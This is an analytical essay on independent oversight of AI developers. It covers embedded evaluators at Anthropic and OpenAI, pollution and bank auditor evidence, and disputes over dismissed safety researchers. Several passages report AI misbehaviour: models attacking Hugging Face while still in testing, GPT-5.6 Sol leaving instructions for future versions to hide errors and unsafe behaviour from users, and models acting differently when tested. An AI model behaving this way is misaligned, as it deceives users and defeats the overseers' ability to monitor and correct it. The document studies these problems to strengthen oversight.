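### One officer at Norhaven, another at its competitor

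When Norhaven launches its model, a central authority has had an officer at the company for two years. The authority has another officer at a competitor that plans to release a similar model in the same week. Each company has agreed not to release any model without the approval of its own officer.

The officer at Norhaven finds that 6% of attacks succeed and refuses approval. The chief executive makes her usual argument that criminals will use the competitor's model instead, so a delay costing $300 million would prevent only $200 million of damage.

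This time the argument fails, because the competitor's officer has run the same test and found that 7% of attacks succeed. The authority holds both models to the same standard, so both companies wait. If the competitor also loses $300 million, the delay costs the two companies $600 million and prevents the full $1 billion of expected damage. Norhaven may lose less than it feared, since its customers cannot switch to the competitor's new model in the meantime. A board committee or a safety officer at one company could not have made both companies wait. The result depends on every developer with a comparable model belonging to the scheme, and a foreign company outside it could still release one.

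The chief executive cannot dismiss the officer, so she writes to the authority, complaining that the officer is too cautious and asking for a replacement. The authority compares the officer's record with the records of the other four, finds nothing unusual and refuses.

A month later the engineers have repaired the safeguards, and both models pass. While writing up the case, the officer learns that two Norhaven engineers noticed the weakness nine weeks before the launch date and discussed it in a staff chat that the officer could not access. One suggested telling the officer, and the other replied that it would be better to fix it quietly first.

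## The case for placing outside evaluators beside the company's own officer

Norhaven's engineers discussed the weakness in a staff chat that the central authority's officer could not read. An officer employed by Norhaven might have been able to read it, but would have depended on the chief executive for pay and promotion. Supporters of embedded evaluators think a developer can have the advantages of both arrangements if it keeps its own safety officer and people employed by another organisation work inside the company to check its claims about its models.

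Supporters argue that rules cannot make an employee neutral. A law can stop a chief executive from dismissing her safety officer, but the officer may still like his colleagues, believe in the product and hope for a promotion. An embedded evaluator has an employer and a career elsewhere, so the company cannot dismiss them. Their presence may also help the officer, who has less reason to soften a bad result if he knows that outsiders have seen it too. The chief executive would also find it harder to get rid of him quietly.

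A school with its own nurse could similarly let a hospital doctor spend a term there, reading the nurse's records and examining some of the children. The doctor could not send a child home, but could tell the governors if the nurse had missed a case of measles.

### Why testing the finished model is not enough

Outside testers have usually received a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Apollo, which studies whether AI models work against their developers, points out that a model can cause serious harm while only the company is using it. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, so examining the final version could not have prevented the attack. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place a model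 runs.

Models may also behave differently when they know someone is testing them, as Apollo and OpenAI found in earlier joint research. Evaluators who can look at training records have other evidence. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes an example that OpenAI published. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. A tester who received only the finished model might never have seen those instructions.

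*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends that evaluators work inside developers continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. The evaluators would first assess each developer's monitoring of its own AI agents, the security limits on those agents, and the alignment of its models.

### Anthropic and Accenture

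In an essay on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Six days later Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first evaluator, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work.

The evaluators will have access "comparable to an employee's", according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). They will be able to watch models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to staff. They will also check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, and they can report incidents. Taken literally, employee-level access would include internal messages. But Anthropic wrote that many details were still undecided, and that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report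 it.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this kind of evaluation. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Anthropic would prefer a pooled fund or the government to pay in the long run. The partnership is not exclusive, and Anthropic was also in talks with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, about taking part at its own expense.

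Anthropic has not offered its evaluators a veto. It said that it would keep training and releasing models while it worked with them, and that it remained responsible for safety.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four groups the company has signed up. Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the company's controls and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will monitor training runs and help correct unwanted behaviour.

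The assessors can use some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each group gets only what OpenAI has agreed that group needs for its task.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out one agreement in detail. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, with access to a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses. They can read the models' raw written reasoning and a selection of OpenAI's unpublished tests. OpenAI must approve each team member and any request for further access. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace.

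The terms set the length of the pilot but not who may end it early. OpenAI could let the pilot continue but hamper the work by refusing further requests for access. Transluce would then be free to publish what it had asked for and what OpenAI had refused.

Transluce controls the text of its public report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask Transluce to remove trade secrets and other non-public information. Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI has not released. Apollo has similar terms, which thezvi quotes at length in the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence because it is confidential, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

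Under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted findings, and Transluce can take complaints directly to the committee. This could matter more than the public report because the committee has relied mainly on management for information, and Transluce gives it a second source, at least for six weeks.

### How much the evaluators can see

Critics point out that this is much less than the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, found that only two of the four groups seemed able to speak to employees and that none could read Slack, the staff messaging system. She told NPR, "Imagine being an 'employee'" with no Slack and a list of approved colleagues (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers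 worry it won't be enough*, carried by Boise State Public Radio).

OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule could do more damage than the lack of Slack access, because the employee most worth hearing may not want managers to know they spoke. Even after an approved conversation, Apollo can publish what it learned only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

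The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October (a later section describes the dispute) have all publicly criticised the terms, thezvi reports. Tomek Korbak, the former technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon. Mikita Balesni recalled hearing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised it.

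The limits may also affect what the evaluators can conclude. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported on 4 December that researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. thezvi points out that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, a task Anthropic has given its evaluators.

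OpenAI answers that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and there is a procedure for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models". Transluce and OpenAI also plan a longer assessment in early 2027, which would cover how test results affect release decisions.

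Four months inside OpenAI is an improvement on the six days that the Hugging Face investigators spent there, and a company has good reason to restrict who can copy its most valuable code. But security does not explain every restriction. If OpenAI trusts an evaluator with training data, it could also trust them to talk to an engineer without telling the company first.

### Ties between evaluators and developers

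More than 100 AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter on 18 September 2026 calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The letter's minimum conditions, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, are that AI developers should not own or govern the evaluating organisation or have other significant commercial business with it, and that no payment should depend on what the evaluators find.

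Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture that same day, and the deal appears to fail the condition about other business. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. An Accenture evaluator who delayed a Claude model could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. Anthropic said it was paying for the work itself because the work was important and urgent. That is a fair reason to begin before a pooled fund exists, but it does not explain why the first evaluator had to be a business partner.

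A developer can formally meet the condition about payment by fixing the fee in advance, so that the evaluator earns the same whatever it finds, and still give the next contract to someone more agreeable. This is the main weakness in the idea that a company cannot dismiss an outside evaluator.

According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but the company's directors and the public should not rely on it as an independent check.

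Evaluators who refuse developers' money can still have ties to them. METR takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, yet critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, question its independence because of its links to Anthropic's staff and investors. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation had finished. People in the industry told Curi that AI research has always been a small world and that former employees of the leading companies are well suited to judging models. Both points are reasonable, and they suggest that evaluators should disclose their connections, since a ban on having any would exclude most of the people who can do the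 work.

### Inspectors who live near the reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, usually at least two at each operating plant. The inspectors are federal employees working at plants mostly owned by private companies. They normally stay at one plant for no more than seven years, so that they don't become too friendly with the people who run it.

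Federal rules require the owner to give the inspectors an office and the same immediate access as regular employees. Staff may not warn one another that an inspector is on the way. Industry fees cover most of the Commission's costs, but a plant cannot choose its inspector or stop paying after a bad report. OpenAI, by contrast, can reject individual evaluators and decides whom Apollo may interview.

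The Commission can also order a plant to shut down, which gives its inspectors' findings more force, but inspectors can still miss a serious danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel. The Government Accountability Office later found that inspectors had known about some of the warning signs but had not recognised how serious they were. An inspector may not understand what they see even after years at a reactor, and an evaluator with six weeks at an AI developer has much less time to learn.

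The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires each nuclear plant to have its own staff who check the quality of its work and are sufficiently independent of cost and schedule pressures. The Commission therefore concluded that a plant needs both outside inspectors and protected insiders. This counts against using embedded evaluators as a reason to leave an AI developer's safety officer unprotected.

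### Insurance instead of chosen auditors

Several American proposals, including the FRONTIER Act, would let private organisations licensed by the state certify that an AI developer is safe. Connecticut has enacted a pilot that allows up to five such organisations. Supporters argue that private specialists understand the technology better than officials do and can update their standards faster. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. An organisation that sets a high standard may lose customers to one that doesn't. The same conflict of interest arises when Anthropic or OpenAI picks its own embedded evaluators. A later section looks at experiments on auditors chosen this way.

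LawAI, a legal research organisation, would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. The developer could still choose its insurer, but an insurer that overlooked a danger would have to pay for the damage. The insurer would therefore have its own reason to find out how safe a model was, and could charge more for a risky one.

For Norhaven, this would take about $10 billion of insurance. Its owners expect to lose $200 million if they release the unrepaired model and $300 million if they wait a month, so they prefer to release. If an insurer had to cover the first $10 billion of damage, its expected payout at a 1% chance of disaster would be $100 million, and it would raise Norhaven's premium by at least that much. Releasing would then cost the owners at least as much as waiting, and with any more cover, waiting would be cheaper.

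Cover on that scale is possible. American reactor operators have roughly $16 billion available for a single accident, mostly from a pool that they would all pay into afterwards. But only a few leading AI developers could share the cost, and insurers have no record of AI disasters to base prices on. An insurer may also collect premiums for years and then go bankrupt, just as Norhaven would, if the damage from a disaster exceeds its wealth. Victims would still have to prove which model had harmed them.

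The insurer would also have to learn about the failed test before it could raise the premium. It would probably want its own evaluators inside Norhaven, so insurance is better seen as a different way to choose and pay evaluators than as a replacement for them.

### Reporting a problem and stopping a release

Embedded evaluators can do part of a safety officer's job. They can examine test results, question the methods and report their findings to people outside management. But someone still has to decide, often within days, whether the safeguards are good enough, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given its evaluators that authority. Most of OpenAI's assessors also work only briefly, on a narrow task, whereas the officer deals with every model throughout the year.

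Outside evaluators are most useful when someone other than the chief executive, such as a board committee, can stop a release but lacks reliable information. If only the chief executive can stop it, the evaluators can tell her little that her safety officer hasn't already told her, and she may release the model anyway.

Publishing the evaluators' findings creates some pressure, but it may come too late. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants assessors to give a company time to fix problems before they publish. That is sensible for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but it means the public may hear about a bad release only after the company has repaired the model. A developer could reduce this problem by promising not to release a model until the evaluators had sent their findings to the board. The evaluators would have no veto,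 but the directors would know about any flaws in time to act.

### Norhaven's staff chat

Four evaluators from a nonprofit are working at Norhaven, with the same access as its employees, when the two engineers notice the weakness nine weeks before the launch. One of the evaluators comes across the engineers' exchange in the staff chat and tells the safety officer that afternoon. The engineers spend a month repairing the weakness, and the model launches on time.

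She was lucky to find it, since Norhaven's staff write thousands of messages a day. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, whose work often missed key details or was simply wrong, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (Its parent company is suing OpenAI, but the investigators themselves described these problems.)

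Under terms closer to OpenAI's, the evaluators cannot read the chat, and neither engineer is on the list of approved employees. One engineer is uneasy about fixing the weakness quietly and stops an evaluator in the canteen. The evaluator explains that she must inform the company before they can discuss it properly. The engineer says it was nothing important and goes back to work.

The weakness then appears in the final round of tests, a week before launch. The safety officer, whose term ends in the spring, writes to the directors that the safeguards blocked 94% of attacks but doesn't mention that 99% was required. The evaluators send the directors both figures. If the directors can halt the release, they now know enough to do so. Otherwise, the chief executive releases the model on Friday, and the evaluators begin negotiating with Norhaven's lawyers over what their public report may include.

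## Does the power to hire and fire change what is reported?

Norhaven's safety officer told the directors that the safeguards had blocked 94% of attacks, but not that the company had promised 99%. Anyone who wants to stop the chief executive from hiring and firing the safety officer assumes that he would have written a fuller report if she had not controlled his job. Researchers have tested versions of that assumption among pollution auditors, in a laboratory and, less directly, in banks.

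### The price of an honest report

Suppose the officer has $4 million in unvested shares, which he loses if he leaves Norhaven before a set date. He thinks there is a 30% chance that the chief executive will dismiss him if he reports the failed test plainly. An honest report costs him an expected $1.2 million. If only a committee of directors can dismiss him, he might put the chance at 5%, which would reduce the expected cost to $0.2 million.

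This calculation is incomplete. An officer with a conscience may report the failure whatever the consequences, and one who cares about his reputation won't want his name on a misleading document. A good officer probably also has other job offers, since experts are scarce. If a competitor would replace $3 million of the lost shares, dismissal costs him only $1 million, and the expected cost at a 30% chance is $300,000. These factors may help explain why an officer appointed by management can still deliver bad news, as OpenAI's safety head did about GPT-6.1 Astra.

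The shares would influence the officer even if nobody could dismiss him. A month's delay costs Norhaven $300 million, or 1.5% of its $20 billion value, which takes $60,000 off the officer's holding. Releasing the unrepaired model carries a 1% chance of destroying the company, which costs him an expected $40,000. Releasing the model therefore leaves him an expected $20,000 better off than delaying it, and the owners benefit for the same reason. That sum matters little compared with the threat of dismissal, but an officer paid only in salary would not have this reason to favour a release.

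### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether such pressures change reports comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which describes a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required its most polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the pollution and sent the results to the regulator, which could fine or close the plant. But the plant chose and paid the auditor.

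Plants could shop around for a lenient auditor, even though the system had strict formal safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. No audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certificate for a false report. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably making up readings.

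The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were eligible for these audits. The researchers randomly put about half of them under new rules and left the rest under the old ones. Under the new rules:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it;
- a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the auditor found;
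- engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeats earned more.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particles in the air. For 73% of plants, they reported readings in a narrow band just below the limit, low enough to be legal but not low enough to look suspicious. When the college engineers measured the same pollutant, 59% of their readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

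The new rules cut that share by about 80%, to roughly one reading in 20. Plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the usual spread between readings. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties once the regulator had reliable figures.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully when the plant had not hired them. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors. This suggests that AI developers may achieve little by carefully choosing a safety officer of good character if the officer then depends on the executive whose plans he judges.

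Duflo and colleagues mention earlier work by Max Bazerman and others, who argued that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, because the bias is psychological. The new rules about hiring and pay had a larger effect than this theory alone would predict. But these auditors spent about three days a year at each plant, and such rules may do less to keep a safety officer impartial if the officer works with the engineers every day.

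### Why one change may not be enough

The researchers made all the experiment's changes together, so they could not isolate the one that bears on the power to appoint, which was taking the choice of auditor away from the plant. The higher fee, the repeat visits or the bonus may have caused much of the improvement in reporting. The researchers do have some evidence, though not from random assignment, that the bonus improved reporting by itself.

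They expected the parts to depend on one another. Repeat visits alone would be a weak incentive, because a reputation for leniency would still win an auditor more business. Random assignment would also fail if the fee did not cover the cost of taking the readings.

The same is true of Norhaven's officer. Suppose outsiders check one in five of his reports, and he always loses his job and his $4 million if they catch him misleading the directors. A misleading report then costs him an expected $0.8 million. If the chief executive can dismiss him, honesty costs him more, at $1.2 million. If only the committee can dismiss him, honesty costs $0.2 million and is the better choice. Without the outside checks, however, even the protected officer saves $0.2 million by misleading the directors. If he considers only money, he therefore needs both the protection and the checks to have a reason to report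 honestly.

An AI safety report is harder to check than a chimney's emissions, which an engineer can measure again a week later, because a verdict on a model's safeguards depends partly on judgment. Repeating Norhaven's tests wouldn't have exposed its officer, because the safeguards did block 94% of attacks. A checker would have had to compare his report with the company's published requirement and notice what it left out.

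Gujarat's auditors were also outside firms competing for customers, so they resemble embedded evaluators more than a developer's own safety officer. The experiment is therefore most useful as a warning about letting Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators. A pooled fund that assigned evaluators to developers, paid them a fixed fee and had someone else repeat part of their work would closely follow the Gujarat scheme. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not hold in other industries or countries.

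### Moving the power to people who want the truth

A laboratory experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the power to hire and fire. *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?* (Mayhew and Pike, 2004) varied who could hire and fire an auditor and measured how often auditors compromised their independence. Auditors did so less often when investors held that power than when managers did.

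In the laboratory, researchers can change one rule and keep the others the same, which was impossible in Gujarat. But participants do not risk losing millions of dollars in shares or have to face their colleagues the next morning. The experiment is good evidence that the power to hire and fire can affect reporting, but weak evidence of how much it would matter at OpenAI.

The new holders of the power also had a reason to use it well, since investors rely on the audit to avoid losing money. At Norhaven, most of the damage from a bad release would fall on hospitals rather than investors, so directors acting only for those investors might prefer a safety officer who worries less about harm to hospitals. Taking the power from the chief executive therefore helps most when the new holder would suffer from a misleading report, or has a duty to the people who would. OpenAI's board committee has such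 a duty on paper, but an ordinary committee that answers to shareholders may not.

### What banks' risk officers can tell us

Two studies of American banks look at people whose jobs are much closer to a safety officer's. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) built an index of how strong and independent the risk management function was at each of the 74 largest listed bank holding companies. The index draws on facts such as whether the company had a chief risk officer and how senior that person was.

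In a later version of the paper, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) report that companies with a higher index before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better performance and less "tail risk" (the danger of rare but very large losses) during it. From 1995 to 2010, companies with a higher index in one year also tended to have lower tail risk and higher returns on their assets in the next.

The index measures the risk officer's standing in the company, not who could dismiss the officer. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied a question closer to this one in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*. In a sample of up to 372 American banks, they compared those whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board with those whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Where the officer reported to the board, the bank's shares lost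 less value in 2007 and 2008 and its return on equity was higher. Aebi and colleagues also found that standard measures of good governance, such as board independence, were mostly either unrelated to performance or associated with worse results.

That contrast favors direct reporting, because it suggests that independent directors may be of little use if bad news doesn't reach them. But neither study was a randomized experiment. A cautious board may give its risk officer a high rank and a direct line to the directors, and may also avoid risky mortgages. Its bank would then have survived the crisis in better shape even if the officer had reported to the chief executive. Statistical controls for a bank's size or ownership cannot fully remove this problem, because caution is hard to measure.

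The studies also measured losses and returns, not whether anyone reported honestly. A risk officer may have told the truth and had no influence, or a bank may have been lucky. A bank's shareholders also lose money when it makes bad loans, so they have more reason to listen to its risk officer than an AI developer's shareholders have to heed a warning about harm to strangers.

In 2021 René Stulz and colleagues found that setting up a risk committee on a bank's board did not reduce the bank's risk on average. They argued that such a committee can still be useful, since its purpose may be to help the bank take the right amount of risk rather than less. Their finding does not contradict Aebi's result, which concerns the officer's reporting line, but it makes it less likely that changing a bank's organisational structure is enough to make the bank safer.

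AI experts favoured such arrangements well before anyone could test them at a developer, and before most of the events that now make them urgent. In 2023 Jonas Schuett, who proposed the three lines of defence for AI, and several colleagues asked 92 experts what the leading developers should do, and 51 replied. On average they agreed with all 50 suggested practices, which included appointing a chief risk officer and setting up a risk committee on the board. Almost all wanted outside audits of models. But the survey collected opinions about good practice, with no data on whether it worked, and respondents could agree with every proposal without having to choose between them.

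### Resignations over safety

The evidence from AI developers consists only of individual cases, mostly reported by people who left on bad terms. Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever led the company's Superalignment team, which worked on keeping future AI systems under control. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. Both men left in May 2024. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities and that "safety culture and processes" had lost out to "shiny products", according to Fortune (2024).

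He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Unnamed insiders told reporters that the team never received its promised share. OpenAI disbanded the team that month.

Leike's case is mainly evidence about power over budgets. He did not accuse OpenAI of asking him to change a finding, and he evidently felt free to argue with its leaders for a long time. But a team that lacks computing power can run fewer tests, so it has less to report. Leike also had somewhere else to go, and joined Anthropic within weeks. This fits the calculation above, in which a good outside offer makes it less risky to be frank.

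Anthropic has lost safety staff as well. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team there, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organisation, how hard it was to let values govern actions. He described general pressure but gave no example of managers ignoring or altering a warning. Outsiders can learn from the letter that a senior researcher was unhappy, but little about whether Anthropic's safety reports are accurate.

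Management can also change who does the job without dismissing anyone. After Aleksander Madry's move in 2024, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over as OpenAI's head of Preparedness, but left the post the following spring to work on healthcare. OpenAI announced neither change publicly at the time, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

Candela wrote that he missed hands-on work, and there is no sign that he had delivered unwelcome findings. Still, two changes of safety head in quick succession make it harder for anyone in the role to build the authority and experience it needs. Requiring management to announce and explain each departure would take little effort and would help outsiders distinguish a career change from a quiet removal.

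All these cases share a serious weakness as evidence. The news covers people who resign in protest, but not those who soften a report and keep their jobs. A company where most staff speak freely could therefore have more public resignations than one where everybody has learned to keep quiet.

### A warning for writing to the board

Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his 2024 dismissal from OpenAI is more directly about reporting. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI did too little to protect its models and research from foreign spies, and he sent it to the board after a major security incident. He says that the human resources department then gave him an official warning for sending it, and that the company questioned him about his views on safety and his team's loyalty before dismissing him (thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, quotes and summarises the account).

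OpenAI has denied that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised led to his dismissal. By his account, the company accused him of leaking because he had shared a document with outside researchers. Both he and OpenAI have an obvious interest in their own versions. But if the warning was as he describes it, it matters whatever the reason for the dismissal, because other employees would have learned from it not to contact the directors who were supposed to oversee their managers.

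That July a group of US senators wrote to OpenAI, which requires its suppliers to let workers report concerns without fear of reprisal. The letter, published by the Office of Senator Schatz, asked whether OpenAI followed the same rule itself and who received the reports. The recipient matters because a promise not to retaliate is worth more if the reports go to someone other than the executive criticised in them.

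### OpenAI's three dismissals

The most important case so far began with a leak about OpenAI's Astra model. On 1 September 2026 the news site The Information claimed that a new technique made the model more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began an internal investigation, and its security staff asked several employees to unlock their personal phones. About a week later the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in separate, simultaneous meetings. This account comes from a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

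Investigators had found that some of the three researchers used disappearing messages on the app Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt. He was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, and was helping METR investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential, and all three deny sharing OpenAI's confidential information with outsiders.

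OpenAI confirmed the dismissals on 1 October. It announced that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports. The researchers describe being given three different reasons:

| Researcher | The reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | He was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, so talking to it was his job |
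| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and he removed company secrets first |
| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once |

Korbak wrote that he received no details and nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its models think (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). Balesni thinks all three were "fired for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI" (Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). Balesni had been promoting a proposal for developers to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read, and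 had discussed it with a board member.

OpenAI denies this. Its research leaders wrote on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They added that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' public letter. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* carries the full statement. But OpenAI did not describe the breach. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself. It is therefore unclear what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong.

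Some of the evidence favours the company. The three had criticised its plans for months and kept their jobs until a leak investigation. In their own letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, they praise the company for having let them disagree openly until then. Korbak and colleagues also mention that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition calling on the industry to slow down, so criticism was not rare. A company that builds valuable and dangerous technology is entitled to protect its secrets, including from well-meaning staff.

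Both sides may also be partly right. A manager may enforce a rule strictly against a persistent critic and overlook the same conduct in a colleague who causes no trouble. Korbak says disappearing messages are normal security practice across Silicon Valley. If so, the best test would be to compare the treatment of the three with that of other employees who used such messages. The investigators also questioned other people, so this comparison might be possible, but only OpenAI has the records.

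If OpenAI had needed a board committee's consent to dismiss safety staff, the committee could have seen those records first, including the secrets in them. It might have reached the same decision, but the decision would have been more credible. A rule protecting only the most senior safety officer would not have helped, because none of the three held that post. In fact, Korbak writes that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him.

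The dismissals may also have changed what other people are willing to report. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside organisations. According to the letter, if normal conduct can suddenly lead to dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". This is second-hand evidence from people with a grievance, but the effect is plausible. If an employee with $4 million in unvested shares now puts the risk of dismissal at 10% instead of 5%, their expected loss rises by $200,000, even though the rules haven't changed. OpenAI could test the claim by publishing how many concerns its staff raised through internal channels before and after October.

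On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three had shared and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Their letter also describes an earlier warning, first reported by the New York Times. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time.

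Those two employees spoke up even though the company could dismiss them at any time. Protecting their jobs would not have made their warning clearer. Sending it to someone who was not responsible for shipping the models on time might have helped more.

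## What changes when the officer is a private company's employee

In 1986 New York City could make all its inspectors general report to one commissioner because it employed them. Nobody could give a similar order to the safety staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, because the two companies have separate owners and directors. They also have no common superior who could settle a dispute between a safety officer and a chief executive.

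A city agency also exists to serve the public, even if its head would rather avoid an investigation. The directors of an ordinary company owe their duties to the company and its stockholders. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a public purpose against the owners' profits, which is not the same as putting the public first. Many of their employees also own shares in the company, a financial stake that an inspector general does not have in a city department.

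### Who may choose and remove the officer

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco but are Delaware companies, so Delaware law governs how they run themselves. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the company, or supervises those who do, unless the company's founding document, its charter, provides otherwise. The bylaws, which are the company's internal rules, or the board determine how the company chooses its officers and how long they serve. A board can often change the bylaws by itself, but changing the charter normally takes a vote of both directors and stockholders.

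A board could vote at a single meeting to give a committee the power to appoint and remove the safety officer, since a Delaware committee can exercise most of the board's powers. The directors could take that power back just as quickly, but a rule in the charter would last longer.

The company would first have to make the safety officer an officer in the legal sense. Delaware requires no particular titles for officers, as the blog post *Delaware Does and Doesn't Define Officer* illustrates, so a "head of safety" may be an officer or just a senior employee. A bylaw that protects officers would not help an employee whose manager can dismiss them at will.

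Delaware's courts have been wary of letting anyone except the directors control these posts. In 2015 a majority stockholder, John Gorman, relied on a new bylaw to remove his company's chief executive and take the job himself. The Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's company disputes, held the bylaw invalid, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Gorman v. Salamone*. Hodgson Russ' *Gorman v. Salamone* explains that a charter, unlike a bylaw, can give stockholders this power.

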